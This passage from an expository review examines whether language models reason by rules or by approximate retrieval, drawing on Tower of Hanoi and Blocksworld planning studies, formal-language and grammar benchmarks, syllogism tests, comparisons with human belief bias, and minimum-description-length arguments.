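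GSM-Symbolic does not measure dependence on frequency in general, because it keeps the type of problem fixed and even its replacement names, foods and currencies are common ones. A model could solve every version of the toy problem because its training text contains thousands of similar problems with other numbers. It would show no drop on GSM-Symbolic, yet it might fail on a type of problem that needs the same steps but rarely appears in print. Conversely, a model with a reliable general method could still score higher on questions whose answers it remembers. To measure dependence on frequency, researchers would need variants that require the same steps but differ in how often they appear in training text.

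## Planning puzzles and formal languages

The Tower of Hanoi gets harder as a player adds disks, but its rules never change. Apple researchers, some of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, used puzzles of this kind to test reasoning models, because they suspected that models had met the usual mathematics tests in training. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four:

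- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In checker jumping, red and blue checkers at opposite ends of a row change places by sliding into the one empty space or jumping into it over a checker of the other colour.
- In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
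- In blocks world, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving the top block of a stack.

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without trained reasoning, along with o3-mini. On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on larger ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the fall began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of tokens left.

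As with the ciphers, a small, constant error rate per step could produce such a collapse. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and collapsed at nine. If it made each move with about 99.3% accuracy, it would succeed in 43% of attempts with seven disks, 18.2% with eight and 3% with nine.

### A hundred moves and four moves

Two of the puzzles give more direct evidence about frequency. In the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made about 100 correct moves before its first error. In river crossing, it made about four. It solved the five-disk tower almost every time but failed at river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues think the likely reason is that river crossing puzzles with more pairs are scarce on the web and so rarely appeared in the training data, but they do not report how many such examples there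 are.

With a boat for two, however, the three-pair puzzle is the same as an old puzzle about three jealous husbands and their wives, which puzzle books often reprint. If rarity caused the failure, the rare part may have been the wording about actors and agents.

The two puzzles also differ in how much work each move takes. A simple rule solves the Tower of Hanoi. On every other move, the smallest disk moves one peg around in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move that disk. River crossing has no such familiar rule at small sizes, so the solver has to try different passengers and check both banks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that there are far fewer possible sequences of 11 crossings than of 255 disk moves, but a solver who knows the disk rule doesn't search through sequences. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026)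 attributes the limits on learning these puzzles to their structure, including the number of available moves and how fast the solution grows.

The Tower of Hanoi allows a closer comparison, because the first 1,023 moves for twelve disks are the entire ten-disk solution. Claude made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. The moves are the same up to that point, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap, although twelve disks means two more to keep track of. Rarity in the training data might explain it, since few people would print all 4,095 moves for twelve disks. But with eight disks, where the solution also starts with the same moves, the first error came at around move 40. Neither rarity nor the number of disks explains why the first error came latest with ten disks, and some of the variation may be chance.

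### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had included such puzzles and counted them as failures. They removed these puzzles from a revised version of their paper, but maintain that the finding stands because the models already failed with three pairs.

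Lawsen's other main objection was that the models reached their output limit or stopped early to avoid reaching it. One model cut short a list of moves "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens per move, Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for the full solution with twelve disks, and eight disks need only about 2,600. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write. However, stopping early would not cause a wrong move 40 moves into a list of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, which never cut off an answer.

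When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. The models could therefore state the procedure, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because the program is a standard exercise in programming courses. Shojaee and colleagues had already tried putting the procedure in the prompt and asking the models to carry it out. This did not help with either the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping, so the models seem to struggle with carrying out a long procedure rather than with finding one.

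Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both disputed puzzles, with ten attempts at each size. They asked for only a few disk moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Splitting up the answer does not reduce the total number of moves, so small errors can still add up.

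On river crossing, the same Gemini model did well with three pairs and a boat for two, and also with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Its training data probably contained few solutions for 100 pairs, but a boat for four makes the puzzle easy, because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and this can repeat until everyone is over. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. Its results therefore match the difficulty of finding a solution better than the size of the puzzle, and they give little support to the idea that models fail on large puzzles because those puzzles are rare in training data.

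All these models date from 2025. Sébastien Bubeck, who works for OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that models "starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". The article gives no test results to support his claim, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the Apple experiments. Other evidence shows that newer models can write much longer correct solutions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a problem about lifts in planning tests.

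### The same blocks under other names

Blocksworld, the research version of the block puzzle, allows a better test of familiarity. A formal description specifies each action, when it is possible and what it changes. For example, the solver can stack block A on block B only if it is holding A and nothing is on B. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues created Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure but different names for the actions and conditions. If "stack" becomes "zorp", the rules for zorping are the same as those for stacking, and every plan for the original works after translation. A conventional planning program, which only manipulates symbols, does equally well on both.

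Corrêa and colleagues applied the same idea to Blocksworld and seven other types of planning problem, replacing all the names with random strings. They wrote 45 new problems of each type, some with hundreds of blocks, whereas the Blocksworld problems in the earlier tests had at most five. The table gives the number solved, with Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning conventional planner, for comparison:

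| System | Blocksworld, usual names | Blocksworld, random names | All 360, usual names | All 360, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

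GPT-4.1, an ordinary model, lost all of its few successes when the names changed. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%, though Gemini wrote much longer chains of thought for the renamed problems and sometimes reached its token limit.

Recognising the problem can't explain most of the model's success with random names. Its chains of thought show that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other types of problem despite the renaming, so it might have drawn on remembered solutions for those. But it never identified the remaining four types, and renaming had about the same effect on both groups, with its total falling from 104 to 97 on the types it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. Recognising Blocksworld under random names also requires matching the relations between the symbols, which goes beyond matching familiar words.

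A smaller experiment replaced the names in stages. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave the same 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary model from 2024. It solved 67.5% with the usual names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. The shortest plans stayed the same length, so the versions are as closely matched as any in planning research. Debnath and colleagues attribute the drop entirely to how easily the model could interpret the names. However, the extra failures included improperly written actions, and meaningless names may also be harder to copy correctly.

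In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) disguised the blocks more thoroughly by turning Blocksworld problems into equivalent operations on an abstract graph. They tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on both versions. The model solved block problems that required retrieving and stacking more than 100 blocks, but with graphs it began to fail at around 90 and failed consistently beyond 150. They accept that this may be partly because the graph presentation is rarer.

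They nevertheless argue that the model simulates the moves step by step, partly because, they say, its successful plans were always the shortest possible. But they also report that it solved about 58% of one set of problems and found the shortest plan for only 21%. Their other evidence comes from the model's chains of thought, which may not describe how it reached its answers.

### Approximate retrieval

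Kambhampati doubts that reasoning models usually learn the procedures their chains of thought seem to follow. He described to Quanta Magazine a process of "approximate retrieval", in which a model has learned from many examples what worked-out steps look like and combines similar steps until it reaches a plausible result. The chain of thought makes the right continuation more probable, even if it isn't a true record of reasoning. Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

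He reads the Apple results as showing a limit on how many steps a model can follow, which he calls its inference horizon. He thinks newer models can follow more steps, mostly because of more examples and better reward signals. He does not deny that the models work, and he called the present "wondrous times" when asked about OpenAI's success with an open mathematical problem.

His main evidence concerns faithfulness, which is whether a chain of thought describes the process that produced the answer. In 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, his lab replaced a model's correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model that the lab trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote an invalid chain followed by a correct solution. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30–60% of the steps written by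 open reasoning models had little causal effect on the models' answers to mathematics questions.

If incorrect steps work as well as correct ones, the model can't be getting its answer by following the steps as written, though it could still be applying a rule internally that the text doesn't describe. These findings therefore weaken any argument that relies on reading a chain of thought, including the argument from Gemini's apparent simulation of moves, but they don't show that the hidden process is retrieval. But the content of the steps sometimes matters. In the cipher experiments, GPT-4 lost most of its accuracy when it wrote asterisks in place of the decoded letters.

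The claim that language models solve problems by approximate retrieval is hard to refute unless it specifies how approximate the retrieval can be, because a supporter can attribute any success to a similar enough example. The claim becomes testable if it predicts lower accuracy on problems that require the same amount of work but are less similar to the training text. Renamed planning problems test this prediction. GPT-4.1's complete failure on them fits it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6% loss counts against any version of the claim in which retrieval depends on familiar words.

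Models may now solve renamed problems because developers have since trained them on such problems, which nobody outside the companies can check. But if that training taught a model to solve problems under any random names, the model would be applying rules to variables, at least for those types of problem. Success on a type of planning problem unlike any published one would be stronger evidence against retrieval. So would an experiment in which changing the model's internal record of a block's position changed the rest of its plan to match.

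### Languages with harder rules

Theoretical computer science provides a way to rank problems by difficulty without relying on puzzles. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In the 1950s, Noam Chomsky arranged such languages in a hierarchy by the type of machine needed to recognise them. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can check that a string alternates between a and b. To check that the numbers of a's and b's match, however long the string, it also needs a stack, adding an item for each a and removing one for each b. If an equal number of c's must follow, one stack is not enough.

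Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, published ChomskyBench in April 2026. Its 115 tasks ask a model to recognise or produce strings, or to simulate a machine and report details such as the number of steps. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the twelve models, with the mean for all twelve:

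| Class of language | Memory needed | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Fixed | 33 | 25 | 33 | 22 |
| Deterministic context-free | A stack | 21 | 7 | 21 | 13 |
| Non-deterministic context-free | A stack, with a choice of moves | 29 | 19 | 24 | 16 |
| Context-sensitive | In proportion to the input | 25 | 21 | 7 | 10 |
| Recursively enumerable | Unlimited | 22 | 22 | 13 | 11 |

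Scores decline overall but not at every step, although Dong and colleagues call the decline strict. GPT-5 did worst on deterministic context-free languages, the second-easiest class. Each class has fewer than 30 tasks, so a single answer can change a score by more than 3 points. Some tasks may also be badly specified. In one printed example, the task is to count the steps a machine takes on the string "abba", but the machine's rules include two different instructions for the same state and symbol, and the only clue to which applies is in a comment.

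The class of a language is also a poor measure of how much work a particular task takes. It determines what type of memory a machine needs to handle strings of any length, but a long string from a simple language can take more steps than a short one from a complex language. Dong and colleagues accounted for this by using overlapping string lengths across classes, and report that accuracy fell more steeply between classes than with length within a class.

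They conclude that the models mostly understood the tasks but made mistakes in carrying them out. A language model that graded the wrong answers usually gave higher marks for understanding the terms than for applying the rules. DeepSeek V3.1 answered 12.5% of the tasks correctly on a single attempt, but with 32 attempts it got at least one correct answer on 39.1%. A model that applies rules with occasional errors would improve in this way, as would one that retrieves a different set of partly memorized steps each time.

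The fall in accuracy is just as ambiguous, because both accounts predict it. A model that applies a rule imperfectly has more chances to make a mistake on harder tasks. If the model instead retrieves approximate matches, harder tasks tend to have fewer close examples in the training text. For example, programmers constantly write patterns for regular languages and match brackets, which is a context-free task, but they rarely write out the steps of a Turing machine. Dong and colleagues found almost no sign that DeepSeek V3.1 had memorised their test items, but their check does not measure how common each type of task is. Difficulty would have no effect only on a system that applied rules without error and had all the memory it needed, and neither account describes language models that way.

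## Grammar and logic with familiar and unfamiliar words

Renaming the actions in a planning problem does not change which plans work. Other researchers have similarly changed only the words in sentences and arguments, keeping the grammatical or logical form. A system that used only form would do equally well with any words.

A test sentence can be unfamiliar in two ways. It can contain a rare word, such as "bhikkhuni" (a Buddhist nun), or it can combine common words in an unlikely way, such as a doctor who delivers mail. Rare words test whether a model applies a rule to words it has seldom seen, while unlikely combinations test whether it can set aside what it has learned about the world.

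### Grammatical pairs with rare words

In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt BLiMP, an established test of 67 grammatical contrasts in English. Each item is a pair of sentences, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. White and Arase generated 1,000 pairs for each contrast at each of three levels of word frequency. A typical noun, verb or adjective in the common version occurs about 11 times per million words of English, while one in the very rare version occurs about once in 14 million.

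In seven models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the common to the very rare version. The largest drop was in Gemma 4 31B, from 78.6% to 76.0%.

Yet the rare words made the sentences themselves far less probable. Between the most and the least frequent words, the log probability per word fell by 2.58 on average, which with natural logarithms makes each word about 13 times less probable. Accuracy hardly moved because the penalty for rare words falls on both sentences in a pair and largely cancels out. Nor can the models have relied much on remembered phrases. In the very rare version, 86.3% of closely linked words, such as a verb and its object, never occur together in COCA, a large collection of American English. The figure for the common version is 17.7%. (Training texts are much larger than COCA, so the models may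 have seen some of these combinations.)

The average drop was small, but accuracy fell sharply on some contrasts. When White and Arase asked six of the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy on one type of passive fell by 15 points from 91.4%. One pair contrasts "Splicers weren't readjusted" with "Splicers weren't flounced", and a reader can reject the second only by knowing that "flounce" takes no object. Accuracy fell by 18 points on another contrast, which depends on knowing whether a word such as "bhikkhuni" refers to a man or a woman. But rare words often helped when the model had to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. White and Arase suggest that common words can mislead the model here, since a word like "bags" can be a noun or a verb.

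Frequency therefore seems to affect what a model knows about a word more than its grasp of grammar. To apply the rule that only verbs with an object can form a passive, a model must know which verbs take an object, and it has had little chance to learn this for rare verbs. This gap is more like not knowing where an obscure person was born than like lacking a rule. Even with common words, the models scored only 76–79%, so they were still far from applying an exact rule. But raw probabilities may understate their ability, since a version of Gemma 4 trained on instructions averaged 88.3% when asked directly.

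Three native English speakers judged 720 of the pairs. On contrasts where the models had declined, the speakers chose correctly in 97.7% of the common pairs they could decide and 87.7% of the very rare ones. They also answered "cannot decide" twice as often for the very rare pairs. On contrasts where the models were stable, the speakers were correct about 98% of the time at both frequency levels. White and Arase treat this as a check on the test items, not a measure of human ability, because the sentences differ between frequency levels. When they kept only pairs on which at least two speakers agreed with the intended answer, the models' drop on the declining contrasts shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so ambiguous items had caused some of the drop.

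### Nested sentences about unlikely events

"The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one clause inside another. With three nested clauses, a sentence becomes very hard to follow: "The clerk that the lawyer that the judge that the reporter quoted praised hired resigned." To work out who did what, the reader pairs the last noun with the first verb, the noun before it with the second verb, and so on outwards. A stack can keep track of these pairs, as it does for the context-free languages of the Chomsky hierarchy.

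Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, prepared 180 plausible and 180 implausible sentences with one to six nested clauses. For the implausible ones, they gave each noun a verb that suits a different noun, so that mailmen prescribe medicine. Easy questions asked who did what, while hard questions asked about the causes and consequences of an action. These are the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in per cent, with and without "thinking", its mode for writing a long chain of thought:

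| Nested clauses | Thinking | Easy, plausible | Easy, implausible | Hard, plausible | Hard, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 99.2 | 95.4 | 44.5 | 51.2 |
| 1 | On | 100.0 | 99.2 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| 6 | Off | 80.9 | 43.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| 6 | On | 94.6 | 91.9 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

On easy questions about the deepest sentences, Claude scored 38 points higher when the sentence was plausible than when it was implausible, but thinking reduced this gap to 3 points. On hard questions, thinking raised scores for both plausible and implausible sentences by more than 40 points. But thinking did not eliminate the effect of content in general. On a middle group of questions, which included counting the people or things in the sentence, thinking raised scores at six clauses from 55.7% to 84.1% for plausible sentences and from 57.4% to 71.0% for implausible ones.

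Madhusudan and colleagues interpret the growing gap in models that answer without thinking as a sign that these models abandon structure and fall back on familiar associations. But a noisy reasoner that still used structure would show the same growth. Tracking nouns and verbs becomes less reliable as the nesting deepens, so a reader who knows this should give more weight to what usually happens, just as the unsure decoder does in writing "queen" instead of "quern".

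The two versions differ in more than plausibility. An algorithm assembled the implausible sentences, which contain odd verbs such as "echolocated" and "pedaled past", while GPT-4 wrote the plausible ones. Swapping the nouns in a plausible sentence, as in "The dog that the cat chased meowed", would have made it implausible while keeping the same words.

### All 256 syllogisms

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. Each of these three statements has one of four forms: all X are Y, some X are Y, no X are Y, or some X are not Y. Combining these forms with the possible orders of the terms gives 256 types of syllogism. Of these, 24 are valid, which means the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A computer program can check all 256 types with a few rules.

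Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, gave every type to GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano. The terms were ordinary words, double words such as "City_Socrates", single letters, or random strings such as "VnWKvqcBsEh1". The table shows how many of the 256 each model judged correctly, and how many it both judged and explained correctly:

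| Terms | GPT-5, judged | GPT-5, also explained | GPT-5-nano, judged | GPT-5-nano, also explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 255 | 239 | 250 | 160 |
| Double words | 255 | 234 | 252 | 230 |
| Single letters | 251 | 236 | 250 | 226 |
| Random strings | 256 | 231 | 247 | 222 |

GPT-5 made no wrong judgements about arguments that used random strings, which cannot have appeared in such arguments in its training text. It made five with single letters, but if both kinds of term were equally hard, five errors would all fall on one kind about 6% of the time. The choice of terms had a large effect only on GPT-5-nano's explanations, which were worst with ordinary words. A system that relied on familiar words should have done best with those.

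Dong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no amount of training data can bring such systems to the level of symbolic logic. By this they mean recognising every valid syllogism and constructing a counterexample to every invalid one, even on inputs unlike the training data. They are right that a perfect score on a finite test does not prove this ability, but that does not show that training cannot produce it.

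In traditional logic, "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply both "all A are C" and "some A are C". One of their arguments is that a model completing "Therefore ... A are C" cannot give both "all" and "some" a probability of 100%, because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 100%. But the probability of a next word does not measure whether a conclusion is valid. A model can answer "valid" with near certainty to each conclusion when asked about them separately, as in this experiment.

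They also argue that training ends once accuracy reaches 100%, so a model could never correct its explanations after that. But ordinary training reduces prediction loss, which stays above zero until the right token has a probability of 1, and developers can also reward correct explanations. Earlier results on the same test, which Dong and colleagues cite, also suggest that models have kept improving. With random strings, GPT-4o gave a correct judgement and explanation 82.4% of the time, compared with 90.2% for GPT-5.

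The remaining experiments used Euler Net, a small network that processes pictures of circles representing sets. Repeated training on its own mistakes raised its accuracy from 56.0% to 97.8%, but it still made errors when given half-circles. These results show how one image network fails on unexpected pictures. A claim about a language model's limits would require varying the amount of its training data, which none of the experiments did.

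The faulty explanations are evidence that GPT-5 explains its judgements poorly, which could matter a great deal in medicine or law. They are weaker evidence about how it reached those judgements, since models often describe a process other than the one that produced the answer.

### Arguments with believable conclusions

Random strings remove meaning from an argument, so they cannot test how a model handles a conflict between meaning and logic. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tests this with 1,280 syllogisms and ten open models. One syllogism, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats", is valid in traditional logic but has a false conclusion.

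When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it recognised all the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 60.9% of those with false ones. It rejected 98.0% of the invalid arguments with false conclusions and 67.5% of those with true ones. The researchers define the content effect as the average of these two gaps:

$$\frac{(100.0-60.9)+(98.0-67.5)}{2}\approx 35 \text{ points}$$

A chain of thought reduced the effect to about 10 points. In Qwen3-14B, which was trained in long reasoning, the effect fell from 21 points to about 1.

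Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a cause inside the models. They averaged a model's hidden states over the arguments it judged valid and subtracted the average over those it judged invalid to get a direction for validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, from the model's judgements of single statements. The cosine similarity of the two directions was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adding the truth direction to the hidden state could switch the model's answer from "invalid" to "valid". The direction for a control task, judging which of two terms is more general, had a similarity of at most 0.13 to the validity direction, so the overlap between truth and validity does not come merely from both tasks having two possible answers.

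This causal intervention shows more clearly than the scores alone that these models, unlike a symbolic logic program, mix form with belief when they give a verdict. The two directions remained similar even when a chain of thought had removed most of the bias, so the written steps may determine the verdict before belief can affect it. Small models remain susceptible to the bias when they answer on their own. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect in Qwen 3 4B, but warns that the data and metrics may not reliably separate such an effect from statistical noise.

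### People make similar mistakes

In experiments by Jonathan Evans and colleagues in 1983, participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. Psychologists call this content effect belief bias. If a content effect showed that a system had no rules, it would show that people have none either.

Content matters even more in the Wason selection task. The participant sees four cards, marked D, F, 3 and 7, and must test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Only D and 7 can break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better if the cards stand for people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. They then check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, who correspond to D and 7. Fewer than half of the academic mathematicians in one study solved the version with arbitrary symbols.

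Practice and size affect human arithmetic too. Adults who know their multiplication tables are slower and less accurate on 8 × 7 than on 2 × 3, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. People also practice small problems more, so, as with GPT-J, it is hard to separate the effects of frequency and difficulty.

Comparing people and models directly requires giving both the same problems. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), a revised version of a paper first posted in 2022 as *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised them. In the published version, they tested people and five models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

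On simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models were both so accurate that no content effect appeared. On syllogisms, both were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. The particular arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even after the researchers controlled for validity and believability.

On the card task, people did no better overall than if they had picked two cards at random. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people and also did better with realistic rules, but they made different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards named in the rule, while the models more often chose a card like F, which cannot break the rule.

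Lampinen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the resemblance between models and people. Models may copy human mistakes from their training text, or models and people may both have adapted to a world in which most statements they encounter are believable. If models are copying, the resemblance is poor evidence that they reason in the same way as people. The researchers propose altering the training text to find out which of its features produce the effect.

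### What the human mistakes imply

One interpretation is that people have rules but apply them unreliably. A mathematician who picks the wrong card can usually see the mistake after an explanation. If so, a language model could also have rules despite showing content and frequency effects. The other interpretation is that people are less symbolic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Lampinen and colleagues lean toward this view, writing that abstract reasoning "may be a graded, content-sensitive capacity in both humans and models". GPT-J did better with frequent numbers, which led Razeghi and colleagues to question whether it was reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues object to the assumption behind such doubts.

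Under the first reading, the case that people use rules must rest on other evidence, such as experiments in which infants recognise a pattern in syllables they have never heard. The human case only removes an objection to the claim that a model uses rules, so that claim would need separate evidence. Under the second reading, exact rule-following is too strict a test of reasoning, but this does not count against the compression account, which might then apply to people as well.

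Defenders of the compression account can reply that the size and pattern of an effect matter, not just its existence. Belief bias is large, but GPT-4's drop in accuracy between shifts 3 and 2 is much larger. Lewis and Mitchell's results support this reply, since people stayed accurate on the simplest letter puzzles when the alphabet was shuffled, while the GPT models did not. The comparison with people can favour newer models. GPT-5 misjudged at most five of 256 syllogisms, but Dong and colleagues did not set belief against logic as Evans did, so the two results are not directly comparable.

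Madhusudan and colleagues also cite this pattern, noting that plausibility helped people at some depths of nesting and hindered them at others, but helped models more as the nesting deepened. Their human data cannot support this contrast, because they tested only one sentence of each kind at each of four depths, with three volunteers per sentence. People's accuracy on the plausible sentences fell to 39% at three clauses and rose to 72% at four, probably because of the particular sentences and people tested.

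Mistakes that follow a recognisable faulty rule can reveal more than scores. Psychologists have long explained children's errors in arithmetic as "bugs" in an otherwise correct procedure. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, extended this idea to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They started from a short program that solves a puzzle and had a language model propose changes to up to eight lines. They kept a changed program only if it reproduced the wrong answer that a person or model had given.

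In one puzzle, the correct rule colours the least common shape red and the others blue. A frequent wrong answer came from colouring the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. The method reproduced 49% of the wrong answers from people and 51% to 63% of those from two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. In both cases, the faulty programs tended to be shorter than the correct one, and their most common fault was relying on the wrong property of a shape.

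However, people and models failed on largely different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the models. People and models can therefore make a similar range of mistakes even when quite different things make the puzzles hard for them.

LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that a program can reproduce an answer without being the process that produced it. They usually found two or more programs for the same wrong answer, and a system that had retrieved an almost suitable rule from memory could also give that answer. The method also provides little evidence about noisy reasoning. On all but the smallest grids, the researchers excluded answers with only one or two wrong cells, because a person could have clicked those cells by accident. A model that applied the correct rule with occasional errors would be expected to give such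 answers.

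## Small models trained from scratch

Most of the models described so far had finished training before anyone tested them, so researchers could only count or estimate how often a task appeared in the training data. Researchers who train small models from scratch choose exactly what the data contains. They can change one property of the data at a time and look inside the network for a rule.

### A table or a rule

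People often present compression and rules as rivals, but a rule can be the shortest way to store data. The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, makes this exact. It selects the model $M$ of some data $D$ that minimises

$$L(M)+L(D\mid M)$$

$L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model. $L(D\mid M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the data using the model, which is the code length that ordinary training reduces.

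For example, there are 90 two-digit numbers and therefore 8,100 two-digit sums. The answers run from 20 to 198, which gives 179 possibilities, so recording one answer takes $\log_2 179$, or about 7.5 bits. A table of every answer takes about 60,600 bits. Suppose that a rule for addition takes 500 bits. (This figure is an assumption, since the true length depends on the language used to write the rule.) The rule then produces every answer at no further cost:

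| Different sums in the data | Table | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 bits | 500 bits |
| 66 | 494 bits | 500 bits |
| 67 | 501 bits | 500 bits |
| 1,000 | 7,484 bits | 500 bits |
| 8,100 | about 60,600 bits | 500 bits |

The table is shorter than the rule for up to 66 different sums and longer beyond that. Repetition does not change this, because a sum that occurs a thousand times still needs only one entry. The table is therefore shorter for a text that repeats the same 50 sums, however long the text is.

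The principle describes an ideal learner, not a real network. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for using more parameters, and GPT-J has 6 billion, enough to store the whole table many times over. Only experiments can show whether training still tends towards the shorter description.

### Items outside the training space

An older paper, *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998), argues that common types of neural network cannot learn a fully general rule, even from varied data. The argument is based on the idea of a training space. It treats each input as a list of features, such as the digits of a binary number. An input lies inside the training space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new.

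In Marcus's example, the learner sees fifteen five-digit binary numbers, each paired with itself, so 00010 goes with 00010 and 01100 with 01100. All fifteen are even, so they end in 0. The learner must then say what goes with 11111, which lies outside the training space because no training example has a 1 in the last place. The adults he asked informally all answered 11111, though 11110 fits the examples equally well.

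A computer's copy instruction would also give 11111, because it treats every digit the same way. The networks in his argument had separate connections for each digit, and training adjusted each connection using only local information. Learning to copy the first four digits therefore didn't teach the network to copy the fifth, which had been 0 in every example. Marcus concluded that such networks could not extend a rule to arbitrary items, but he acknowledged that a network designed to operate on variables might do so.

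Infants seem to extend patterns to new items by seven months of age. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues played infants sentences of made-up words that followed either an ABA or an ABB pattern. The test sentences used new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the sixteen infants preferred the sentences with the pattern they had not heard before, which they could not have done by remembering particular words. Other psychologists replied that the infants might still be learning statistically, using mechanisms that help such learning generalise well and that might themselves be learned.

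### Attention heads that represent roles

Yang and colleagues gave the same patterns to Llama3-70B, a model trained on ordinary text. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made of randomly chosen English tokens. For example, after "pen cup pen", "dog sun dog" and "hat box", the correct continuation is "hat". The model was right 95% of the time, even though random words have no familiar associations that could help it.

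The researchers traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, connect the third word of an example to the earlier word that matches it. They copy mainly the position of the earlier word, which amounts to "same as the first" or "same as the second", whatever the word is.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use these roles from the complete examples to predict the role of the missing word.
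- Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the word that has the predicted role in the unfinished example and raise its probability.

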